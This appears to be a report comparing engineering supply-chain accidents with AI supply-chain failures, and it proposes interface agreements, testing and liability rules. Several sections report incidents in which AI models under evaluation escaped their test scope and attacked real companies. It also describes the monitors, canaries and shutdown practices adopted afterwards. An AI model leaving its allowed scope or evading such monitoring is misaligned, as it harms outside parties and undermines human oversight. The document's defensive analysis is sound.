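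Spirit had 26 people at the factory, all local contractors, and none could see the system Boeing used to track the repair. On 6 September, a Spirit mechanic recorded that the rivets were new; Spirit later said he had confused the aircraft with another. Boeing's inspectors found the old rivets under fresh paint. Spirit then judged them acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. Somebody at Boeing opened the plug on 18 September, which required removing the bolts.

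Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone opened a finished part. The record would have listed the steps for putting the part back and required an inspection afterwards. Nobody created one, although someone had noted in the tracking system the day before that a removal would need a record first. The door team's most experienced member was on leave.

Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was at work. At about 18:39, Boeing employees discussing the aircraft's interior exchanged a photograph of the plug that shows no bolts in the three places where they would have been visible. The next day, a quality inspector gave final approval for the rivet work by checking that earlier steps had signatures, without looking at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug.

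The missing record could mean that nobody had opened the plug, or that somebody had opened it without recording it. In the hospital case, a message without a medicine list was ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases people proceeded as if the absence were harmless.

The Alaska Airlines aircraft made 154 flights while its door plug gradually moved upwards, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*. The NTSB attributes the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, with ineffective oversight by the FAA as a contributing factor. The removal procedure had caused problems for at least ten years. Boeing had records of 62 earlier occasions when staff opened or removed such a plug, but that count would leave out any that nobody recorded.

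The plug had to be opened because of problems with a supplier's rivets, and Spirit's mechanics worked beside it while it was open, although a sceptic could still call this an accident inside Boeing. A single record that both companies could see and had to close might have given someone a second chance to ask about the bolts.

The FAA ordered inspections the next day, and by the end of January airlines had inspected all but 4 of the 171 affected aircraft. Every inspected plug had its bolts. Boeing and Spirit have since designed a device that stops workers from fitting the wall panels unless the plug is secure. The new bolts also hang from cords when removed, so a missing bolt is easy to see. The NTSB recommended that Boeing fit the new design to aircraft already in service, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*.

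### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from the well beneath it and exploded, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. A presidential commission published its report on the accident in January 2011.

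The commission's investigators found that Halliburton had sent BP laboratory results in March that included a failed stability test on a very similar cement. BP did not act on the failed test, and the investigators found no sign that Halliburton had pointed it out or that anyone at BP had asked about it.

On the day of the accident, the crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well. Pressure in the drill pipe repeatedly rose again, which meant the cement was not holding. BP's and Transocean's men on the rig settled on a harmless explanation and accepted a reassuring reading from another pipe. Neither company had given them a standard procedure for interpreting the test, and the regulator didn't require one. The crew then pumped in seawater to replace the heavy drilling fluid that was holding back the oil.

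Transocean had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months before the Deepwater Horizon accident. It wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The commission concluded that better communication within and between the companies, along with better decisions and training, would have prevented the accident. New US rules later required companies to run this pressure test on such wells and to specify in advance what counts as a pass.

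### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had bought the car from Volvo and added its own automated driving system. The car came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its system was driving. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the two companies' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from two systems.

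With Volvo's automatic braking switched off, only Uber's software and a human operator could prevent a collision. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The operator was looking at her phone. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was judging its own product, but the result is plausible because the system was designed to prevent such collisions.

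Uber resembles a fine-tuner that loses a developer's safeguard, except that Uber knowingly turned off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. It had a reasonable technical motive but overestimated how well the replacement for that braking would work. Uber later changed its cars so that Volvo's braking stayed on.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small data file to help the software recognise a type of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file required 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

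CrowdStrike's automatic checker had also assumed there would be 21 inputs. Earlier files had passed because none of them used the 21st. The software firm's test of its chatbot had a similar gap.

CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run an older version of its main software until others had tried the new one. Some probably thought this protected them from a bad update, but the setting didn't apply to data files. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty data file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and many needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

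### The accidents beside the AI cases

| | Boeing 787 and 737 | Deepwater Horizon | Uber | CrowdStrike | AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification of the component** | Detailed, but the 787 analysis missed a spreading short circuit | Detailed for the cement, lacking for the pressure test | Detailed for Volvo's brakes, incomplete for Uber's software | Exact, but two parts disagreed | Exact for message formats, partial for behaviour |
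| **Traceability** | Part and build records, with one vital record missing | Laboratory reports, rig data and witnesses | Sensor data and video | The faulty file was known within hours | Often good for a model's actions, poor for training data and changes by hosts |
| **Speed of change** | Months or years | Days, as BP revised its plans | Frequent software changes | Minutes | Minutes for a hosted model |
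| **Ability to test on receipt** | Good for samples, but some tests destroy the part | Only once the cement was in the well | Good, on a closed track | None for this type of file | Easy to begin, but hard to cover every use |
| **Recall** | The regulator can ground every aircraft | Impossible, and oil flowed for 87 days | Uber stopped its tests | Fast withdrawal, slow repair | Immediate for hosted models, impossible for published weights |
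| **Investigator's powers** | The NTSB can compel evidence | Federal agencies could compel evidence, but the commission could not | The NTSB can compel evidence | The main account is the company's own | Mostly whatever access the company allows |
| **Who is harmed** | Passengers and crew | Workers and people on the coast | A pedestrian | Customers, and the public who relied on them | Users, and outsiders such as Hugging Face |

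CrowdStrike's column is closest to the AI cases on speed, recall and investigation, even though its software is not a language model. Some features that seem peculiar to AI supply chains are therefore common to any software that a supplier can update remotely. The clearest difference, shown in the first row, is that an engineer can state CrowdStrike's error in one sentence and write a check that will always catch it, while nobody can write an equally complete check for whether a chatbot will give safe advice.

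### Do AI supply chains lack the usual protections?

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) claims in its abstract that AI supply chains lack the modularity, redundancy and conventional practices that let other industries find, isolate and easily correct failures. The paper argues for this claim but does not measure it, and includes no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. The five accidents allow a rough test of each part of the claim.

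Modularity means building a product from separate parts that can be replaced or shut off individually. Boeing relied on it when it put a steel box around the battery and left the rest of the aircraft almost unchanged. AI products are only partly modular. A company can often switch to another model by changing a line of code, and people can use a component without understanding it. Widder and Nafus blamed modularity for the way AI engineers pass responsibility to one another. But a fault in one model can spread into another through training, and nobody can then remove it.

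AI engineers can isolate some faults precisely. The engineer who investigated Kimi K2's missing tool calls found the cause by assembling the model's input by hand. Anthropic replayed parts of its test breaches with one sentence added to see how the model's behaviour changed. Investigators of the Macondo well blowout could not rerun the minutes before it with a different instruction.

Redundancy distinguishes AI from older industries less clearly. Different AI models often make the same mistakes, but the older industries' backups also failed together. The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon should have caught the bad cement, but the crew misread the result. In Tempe, Uber had disabled one safeguard, and the remaining two failed. At Renton, the inspection and the repair depended on the same record, so one omission from it caused both to fail.

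The claim is strongest for conventional practices. After the door plug blew out, the FAA knew which aircraft had the same part and could order an inspection of each. A model developer that publishes its weights has no equivalent list of the systems that use them. Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI companies also have few shared standards for keeping records across a supply chain, so an organisation may not know that a supplier's supplier exists.

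However, conventional practices didn't prevent any of the five accidents. Hopkins and colleagues themselves cite CrowdStrike as a case in which great harm followed even though the software industry had established good practices. Five accidents can't show how often those practices work, because accident reports don't cover the faults that inspectors caught in time. The 171 aircraft are better evidence, since every inspected plug had its bolts. To get comparable evidence for AI, somebody would have to check all the products built on a model after one of them had failed.

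### Three kinds of market

Hopkins and colleagues also ask how market structure affects what happens after a failure. They imagine a hospital with a patient records platform, a model that turns doctors' speech into notes, and a second model that uses the records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but misunderstands some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The sepsis warnings become less accurate, patients suffer, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product, although its maker did nothing wrong.

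Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses: stopping the harm, repairing the damage, compensating the victims and preventing a repeat. Each requires a possible remedy that the necessary parties either agree to or have to accept. The table summarises their view of the hospital's position.

| Market | Who supplies the parts | Can the hospital stop the harm? | Can somebody repair the fault? | Hospital's bargaining power |
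|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical integration | One firm supplies everything and competes with similar firms | Yes, but it may have to leave the whole system | Yes, because one firm controls every part | Moderate, since it can compare competitors |
| Horizontal integration | One firm supplies all the models, while the records platform is independent | Yes, but it must give up both models | Yes, if enough customers complain or a regulator steps in | Low |
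| Free market | A different firm supplies each part | Yes, by changing the sepsis model | Perhaps, if the firms can trace the fault | High |

In a free market, the hospital has the most power but the least information. It can replace the sepsis model in a week, but the new one may rely on the same faulty notes and give bad warnings too. With a single supplier, one company can see every part, but it may hide the fault or wait to fix it until more customers complain. Under horizontal integration, the independent records platform handles both incoming notes and outgoing warnings, so its operator could detect the change early if it had a reason to look.

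The hospital can stop the harm in all three markets, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that AI supply chains make failures hard to correct. The conflict probably arises because the table starts from a harm that somebody has already noticed. In the example, the hospitals notice the bad warnings but not the speech update that caused them.

The aviation cases suggest that ownership matters less than the table implies. Boeing's own staff opened the plug without recording it, and Milch and Laumann found similar failures between units of one oil company. Boeing moved towards vertical integration when it completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems in December 2025, and this may still make it easier for the two workforces to share records.

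### Fast correction and slow detection

A company that hosts a model can correct it for every customer at once. When Anthropic reversed a setting in 2025 that had put Thai characters into English answers, the fix applied from the next request, and customers had nothing to install. By contrast, Boeing needed about three months to return the 787 to service, and airlines had to modify each aircraft. The evidence on this point is against Hopkins and colleagues.

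The delay in Anthropic's case came earlier, in finding the faults. The wrong setting was in place for eight days, and more than five weeks passed between the start of the first fault and the company's announcement that it had found the causes of all three. Physical accidents tend to be obvious within seconds, as the hole in the side of the 737 was, and then take months to fix. A faulty AI model can give plausible answers for weeks, even if correcting it then takes only minutes.

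Because CrowdStrike controlled every customer's updates, it could withdraw its faulty file in 78 minutes, but it could also crash millions of computers in that time. If a company releases each change to a small group first, both mistakes and fixes spread more slowly. This is usually worthwhile, as long as somebody checks the first group's results before the next group receives the change.

A company can correct only the models it still controls, and a correction can't undo the effects of earlier answers. If the hospital's software firm fixes its chatbot on Friday, that doesn't help a patient who took ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice on Monday. Models with published weights are harder to correct than aircraft, because nobody can take every copy out of use, as a regulator can by grounding a fleet.

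### Good records and the power to demand them

AI investigators sometimes have far better records than the NTSB. After the Hugging Face incident, outside reviewers could read much of the agents' reasoning. In the investigation at Boeing's Renton factory, dozens of people made statements and 17 of those from the production line also gave interviews, but the NTSB still couldn't establish who had opened the door plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work. AI companies that delete their logs after a few weeks create the same problem for investigators.

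Aviation investigators lose other evidence in the same way. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight held two hours of sound and recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. The NTSB says such losses have affected more than 20 of its investigations since 2018. A 2024 law requires airlines to replace their old recorders with ones that hold 25 hours within six years.

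The NTSB's advantage is its authority over the companies it investigates. Its investigating group for the 787 fire included people from Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and Japan Airlines, according to the NTSB's *Airworthiness Factual Addendum Testing*. Every link in the supply chain was therefore represented, under an investigator who worked for none of the companies. When Boeing discussed the door plug investigation with journalists without permission, the NTSB stopped sharing information with it. OpenAI's outside reviewers, by contrast, could examine only what the company had agreed to.

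US law also bars lawyers from using an NTSB report as evidence in a claim for damages, so a supplier can help the NTSB identify a cause without giving claimants a report they can use against it. The rule doesn't remove every reason for silence, since nobody admitted to opening the plug. Irregular and its customers have no similar legal protection when they exchange findings.

### Familiar causes and new ones

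Unstated assumptions appear in all five accidents and in the AI cases. Boeing assumed that a short circuit would stay in one cell, and Anthropic assumed that a network was closed. In each case, another company or a simple test could have corrected the assumption. Poor oversight of contractors is almost as common. Boeing's oversight stopped at Thales, much as a hospital's knowledge of its chatbot may stop at the firm that sold it. The Grenfell Tower fire followed the same pattern in the building industry.

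The evidence for time pressure is more mixed. BP's well was behind schedule, and the commission noted that many of the companies' risky decisions saved time. At Renton, the aircraft kept moving along the production line while its rivets still needed repair, so other workers covered the plug before anybody had inspected it. Boeing now holds an aircraft back until it reaches certain milestones, unless managers have assessed the risk of moving it. Irregular's chief executive also blamed time pressure. But the NTSB doesn't list time pressure among the safety issues in the 787 fire, and an investigator shouldn't assume it was a factor.

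Products in other industries also lack full specifications, though to a lesser degree than AI systems. The 787's battery had pages of requirements that omitted a crucial one. But when UL short-circuited 17 cells, it learned something about every cell of that design, because they all obey the same physics and chemistry. A chatbot may answer many questions about ibuprofen safely and then fail on another because the patient phrased it differently. AI testers therefore need many more examples, and they have to repeat the tests whenever somebody changes the model or its instructions.

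The other difference is that an AI model acts on what people tell it, whereas a battery behaves the same whatever its label says. The models in the 2026 test breaches attacked real companies partly because they were told in their instructions that there was no internet connection, so the false statement contributed to the accident as directly as a physical defect could. In this respect, a model is more like a contractor's employee than a component. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, for example, also went ahead after accepting a false explanation.

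An AI model is only partly comparable to an employee. A mechanic at Renton could have asked a colleague about the bolts, and would probably have remembered the answer for the rest of the shift. Mythos 5, by contrast, was much less likely to stop at once if a few turns had passed since it read a reminder of its limits. An interface agreement for an AI product therefore has to cover what the companies tell the model as well as what they tell each other.

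## Setting the terms of a handoff and checking that they hold

Carmakers and offshore oil companies have long written agreements about their handoffs, and a hospital using a chatbot could borrow much from those agreements. But an agreement protects patients only if somebody regularly checks that both sides are keeping to it.

### How carmakers and oil companies write down a handoff

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems. It requires a carmaker and a supplier that share safety work to sign a development interface agreement. Each side names a safety manager. Together they agree on the safety tasks, who will do each one, which documents they will exchange and how often the supplier's part may fail.

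This works when the supplier knows which car the part is for. But many chips and programs are general products, and the standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its maker has to make assumptions about how customers will use it. A chipmaker might assume, for example, that another component will cut the power if the chip stops sending a regular signal. The chipmaker documents this assumption and passes it on with the chip, and the carmaker must check it against the real car. If the car has no such component, the carmaker has to work out the consequences and, unless it can show that the difference is harmless, either the car or the chip has to change.

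In offshore drilling, the oil company and its drilling contractor each have their own safety procedures. A bridging document records whose procedure applies to each task and who decides what to do if two procedures conflict.

BP and Transocean had a bridging document for the Deepwater Horizon. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2012 that it covered only six matters of personal safety, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. The document did not mention losing control of the well. US rules issued in 2013 gave every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work without fear of reprisal.

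### What carries over to a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is a safety element out of context, since its developer doesn't know who will use it or for what. The developer can still record the conditions it tested. A statement such as "Tested in English, without tools, in conversations of up to 20 messages" would have been more useful to the maker of the Kumma teddy bear than a general warning about long conversations. A bridging document would also have suited the hospital, because it would have put the privacy office's rule next to the software firm's need for a medicine list.

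Other parts of the car standard are hard to apply to AI models. A chipmaker can list the main ways a chip fails and estimate how often each will happen, but nobody can do this for a model's answers. A chip stays as it was when the carmaker bought it, whereas a host can replace a model overnight. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the developer's test results may no longer apply. A chipmaker that sells to carmakers knows roughly how they use its chips, while a model developer has customers as varied as hospitals, toy makers and banks.

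*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a company may not know about the risks in a model it uses. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' parts interact. A written agreement can deal with confidentiality. The other two kinds of risk are usually found only by testing the finished product, so the agreement has to include tests as well as statements.

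### A one-page agreement for the hospital chatbot

The draft below is between the hospital and the software firm. The numbers and deadlines are illustrative. The hospital's chief pharmacist and privacy officer should sign it, along with the person at the firm responsible for training the model.

| Clause | What the two sides agree | Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | The app sends a medicine list with every question, or the entry "none" or "unknown", but no name. Without a list or "none", the chatbot gives no dose. It always directs emergencies to an ambulance. Each side shows the other its instructions to the model | Software sends a planted question without a list every day | The planted question gets a dose, or "unknown" entries suddenly increase |
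| **Tests on receipt** | Before each release, the hospital puts 300 questions without a list, and 300 typical patients' questions, to the finished app | A pharmacist reads a sample of the answers and records the result with the version number | The app gives any dose without a list, or a version goes live without a recorded result |
| **Notice of changes** | Each side gives ten working days' notice of changes to the model, its instructions, its host or the app. Urgent safety fixes need notice the same day | Every answer carries version numbers, which the app compares with the approved ones | An unapproved number appears, or answers to a fixed set of questions change while the number doesn't |
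| **Log retention** | Both sides keep messages, answers and version numbers for 12 months, and longer after an incident | Every three months, each side asks the other for an old record chosen at random | The record is missing or takes more than two days to find |
| **Authority to stop** | The hospital's duty pharmacist and the firm's duty engineer can each switch off the chatbot alone. Restarting it requires both. Patients see a staffed phone number instead | Two unannounced drills a year | The chatbot still answers after 15 minutes, or the person on duty asks a manager for permission |
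| **Incident notice** | Each side reports harm, near misses and serious faults within 24 hours, including faults found at another customer. The firm tells the model's developer if the original model may be involved | Twice a year, a doctor files a report marked as a test | The report never reaches the people who train the model, or one side learns of a real incident from the news |
| **Later review of old runs** | Within ten working days of finding a fault, the firm lists every answer the faulty version gave. The hospital contacts patients at risk | Once a year, the hospital names an old version and asks for its answers | The firm can't produce the list, or has to piece it together by hand |

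The 300 questions without a list give useful but limited protection. If the app wrongly gave a dose in response to 1 in 100 such questions, the chance that none of the 300 would reveal the fault would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it did so for 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 74 per cent. The first clause therefore also requires a daily check and a rule that withholds the dose.

The privacy officer has good reason to hesitate over the logs. A rare combination of medicines can identify a patient even without a name, and a year of records would make a leak worse. The hospital could hold the messages and let the firm keep only the version and request numbers, but the firm's staff would then need quick access to the messages during an investigation.

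The last two clauses adapt a proposal from a commentary that SC Media published after the test breaches. Under the proposal, a company that buys an AI test should receive a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment and its actual network settings. The evaluator should warn every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. Customers should also be able to ask which of their past runs used that environment. The proposal limits warnings to serious faults in something the customer actually used, which should keep customers from getting so many notices that they ignore them.

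Finding old runs is difficult even for a company with many engineers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's first search missed the January breach. By running a drill on an old version, the software firm could find such a gap before a patient's safety depended on it.

### What changed after the test breaches

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each test. The evaluator also has the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. Every challenge must be solvable. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the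 model leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody leaves a connection open. In the test breaches, an open connection made the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

These practices would probably have prevented most of the breaches, but they cover only part of what an interface agreement needs. Anthropic's published version has no terms on log retention, notice to other customers or later review of old runs, though its contracts may include them.

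Irregular says it is expanding manual review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It wants companies to agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident, and it wants evaluators to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching website since the last one. It has promised a white paper on good practice, including when tests should have internet access.

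Internet access is likely to remain difficult to set terms for. Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate a model. Anthropic accepts that there will be exceptions and says it will work with the evaluator to decide whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. An agreement that banned access would be easier to check but make some tests less realistic.

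After its models acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tightened internet access in its tests, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

### Guidance for evaluators

When the breaches became public, the newest international guidance didn't cover this kind of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for outside evaluators, but it excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for advice on configuring isolated environments. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance's completion on 23 July, two days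 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should let agents reach only approved addresses and should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They should shut an agent down if it misbehaves or if a monitor fails. After an incident, they should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and confirm that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses to them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the practices draw on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents.

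The Australian government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises evaluators to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and to test emergency shutdown procedures. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

The US practices are voluntary, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements either. A voluntary document can still have some force if customers write it into their contracts.

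### Whether anyone has verified the changes

No outsider appears to have published a check of whether Anthropic's partners follow its practices or whether Irregular has kept its commitments. Anthropic describes what it asked partners to do but not how it would find out whether they did it. AISI had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but AISI itself wrote the public account of its changes.

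Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that a testing partner left internet access on although the instructions required it to be off, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic had earlier blamed a misunderstanding as well as a wrong setting. The filing is one side's account, and the instructions are not public. But if it is accurate, the two companies already had the right term in writing and needed somebody to test whether internet access was off.

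METR is the outside organisation best placed to check Anthropic, because it now has employee-level access and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. When METR staff examined part of Anthropic's August risk report, they had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. But the new terms, as published, don't mention Irregular's test environments.

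Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that they have no uniform rules and face an imbalance of power. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in these conditions misses people who recently worked for the company under test or have a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman also argues that the conditions can't stop a company from rewarding a favourable report with future access. This is a critic's reading of one set of rules, and it doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a result. But the concern about future access applies even to evaluators with no financial ties to the company.

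Published results would be more convincing than further promises. Irregular could invite an outside engineer to check whether a random sample of its test environments can reach the internet, then publish how many were checked and how many could. Even a report that three out of 200 could reach the internet would be evidence that someone had checked.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build from them. It defines a "provider" as an organisation that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name.

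Article 53 requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The minimum information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the type and origin of its training data, but not the reason for each safeguard. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

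Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out who is responsible for a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical products. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The earlier provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless the earlier provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an interface agreement.

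Other articles set minimum terms for deployers of high-risk systems, who must keep the logs they control for at least six months and immediately tell the provider about any serious incident.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as choosing job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If the hospital's chatbot is a medical device that needs outside approval, its makers probably have until August 2028.

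Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens only if the further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out how much that was, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Suppose the software firm's model has 70 billion weights, and the firm trained it three times on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That makes 30 million tokens. Engineers estimate training computation as six operations per weight per token, so the firm used

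6 × 70,000,000,000 × 30,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is less than a two-thousandth of the threshold, but it was enough to stop the model from asking about other medicines. The threshold measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how that training affects safety. The firm may still be the provider of the chatbot if it is classed as a high-risk system, and the hospital could take over that role by putting its own name on the chatbot.

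The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A contract between companies can't remove their liability to the person who was hurt.

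Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the companies that Claude models broke into could not have used it. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so the software firm might argue that a wrong dose is just wrong information. The patient's lawyer would reply that the software was defective because it gave a dose without asking a question. National courts will have to settle this.

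### Joint liability or liability for the party with most control

When several companies are liable for the same harm under the directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then recover a share from the others. The alternative is to make only the company with the most control responsible.

Making one company pay gives it a strong reason to prevent the harm, because it knows in advance that it will be liable. It also means that a careful company doesn't pay for a careless one. But in the hospital case, either organisation could have prevented the accident alone. A court would struggle to say which had more control, and the patient would have to wait for the answer. If the court chose the software firm and the firm was bankrupt, she would get nothing. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their contracts so that someone else appeared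 to be in control.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the organisation that uses the AI still mainly responsible. It argues that placing the whole burden on one company would make that company answer for things it couldn't know or change. Microsoft helped to fund the research, but the proposal would add to the duties of suppliers like Microsoft. The proposal concerns duties to regulators, so it supports a similar division of damages only by analogy.

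Joint liability is the better rule for the patient, and the companies should then divide the bill according to how much control each one had. An interface agreement would help them do this because it records what each company promised to do. The main drawback of joint liability is that the company with the most money may have to pay for partners that can't. A large developer might respond by refusing to supply hospitals, though nobody yet knows how common this will be. The directive gives small software suppliers some relief by allowing a manufacturer that uses their software to agree by contract not to recover its costs from them.

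### Paperwork and bargaining power

A sceptic can point to many agreements that changed nothing. The Deepwater Horizon's bridging document covered protection from falls but not control of the well. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a case from the electronics industry, in which Brazilian police found in 2021 that companies had been illegally taking gold from indigenous land since 2015. Some of that gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles. The technology companies concerned had codes of conduct for their suppliers. Google required certified sources but ruled out a scheme of independent audits.

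These cases are good evidence against relying on agreements that nobody tests. Each check in the hospital's draft can fail visibly, for example when a planted question is answered with a dose, or when staff find during a drill that the duty engineer's phone is switched off. Checks can become routine too, so the hospital should vary the planted questions and occasionally ask somebody new to write them. If a check has not failed in two years, staff should break something on purpose to see whether the check detects it.

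A list of assumptions can also become a disclaimer. The software firm could write that the hospital must verify every answer, even though no hospital can do that with a chatbot that replies within seconds, and then blame the hospital for any accident. The two sides should therefore accept an assumption only if the organisation responsible for meeting it has a practical way to do so.

Small deployers have a harder problem, because a large supplier may offer only its standard terms. Brown notes that small businesses may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. He wants regulators to require suppliers to pass on essential information and give customers a way to report problems up the chain. Hospitals could also negotiate as a group, since one agreement for 50 hospitals costs a supplier little more than an agreement for one.

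Even without a signature, the hospital can make its own app withhold questions that lack a medicine list, test each version it knows about, keep its own logs and switch off the service. It can also send the same questions every day and look for changes in the answers. But it can't force the firm to disclose faults found at other customers or to trace old answers to a faulty version. If the firm won't put a version number on its answers, the hospital can't know whether it is still using the product it tested, and should look for another supplier.
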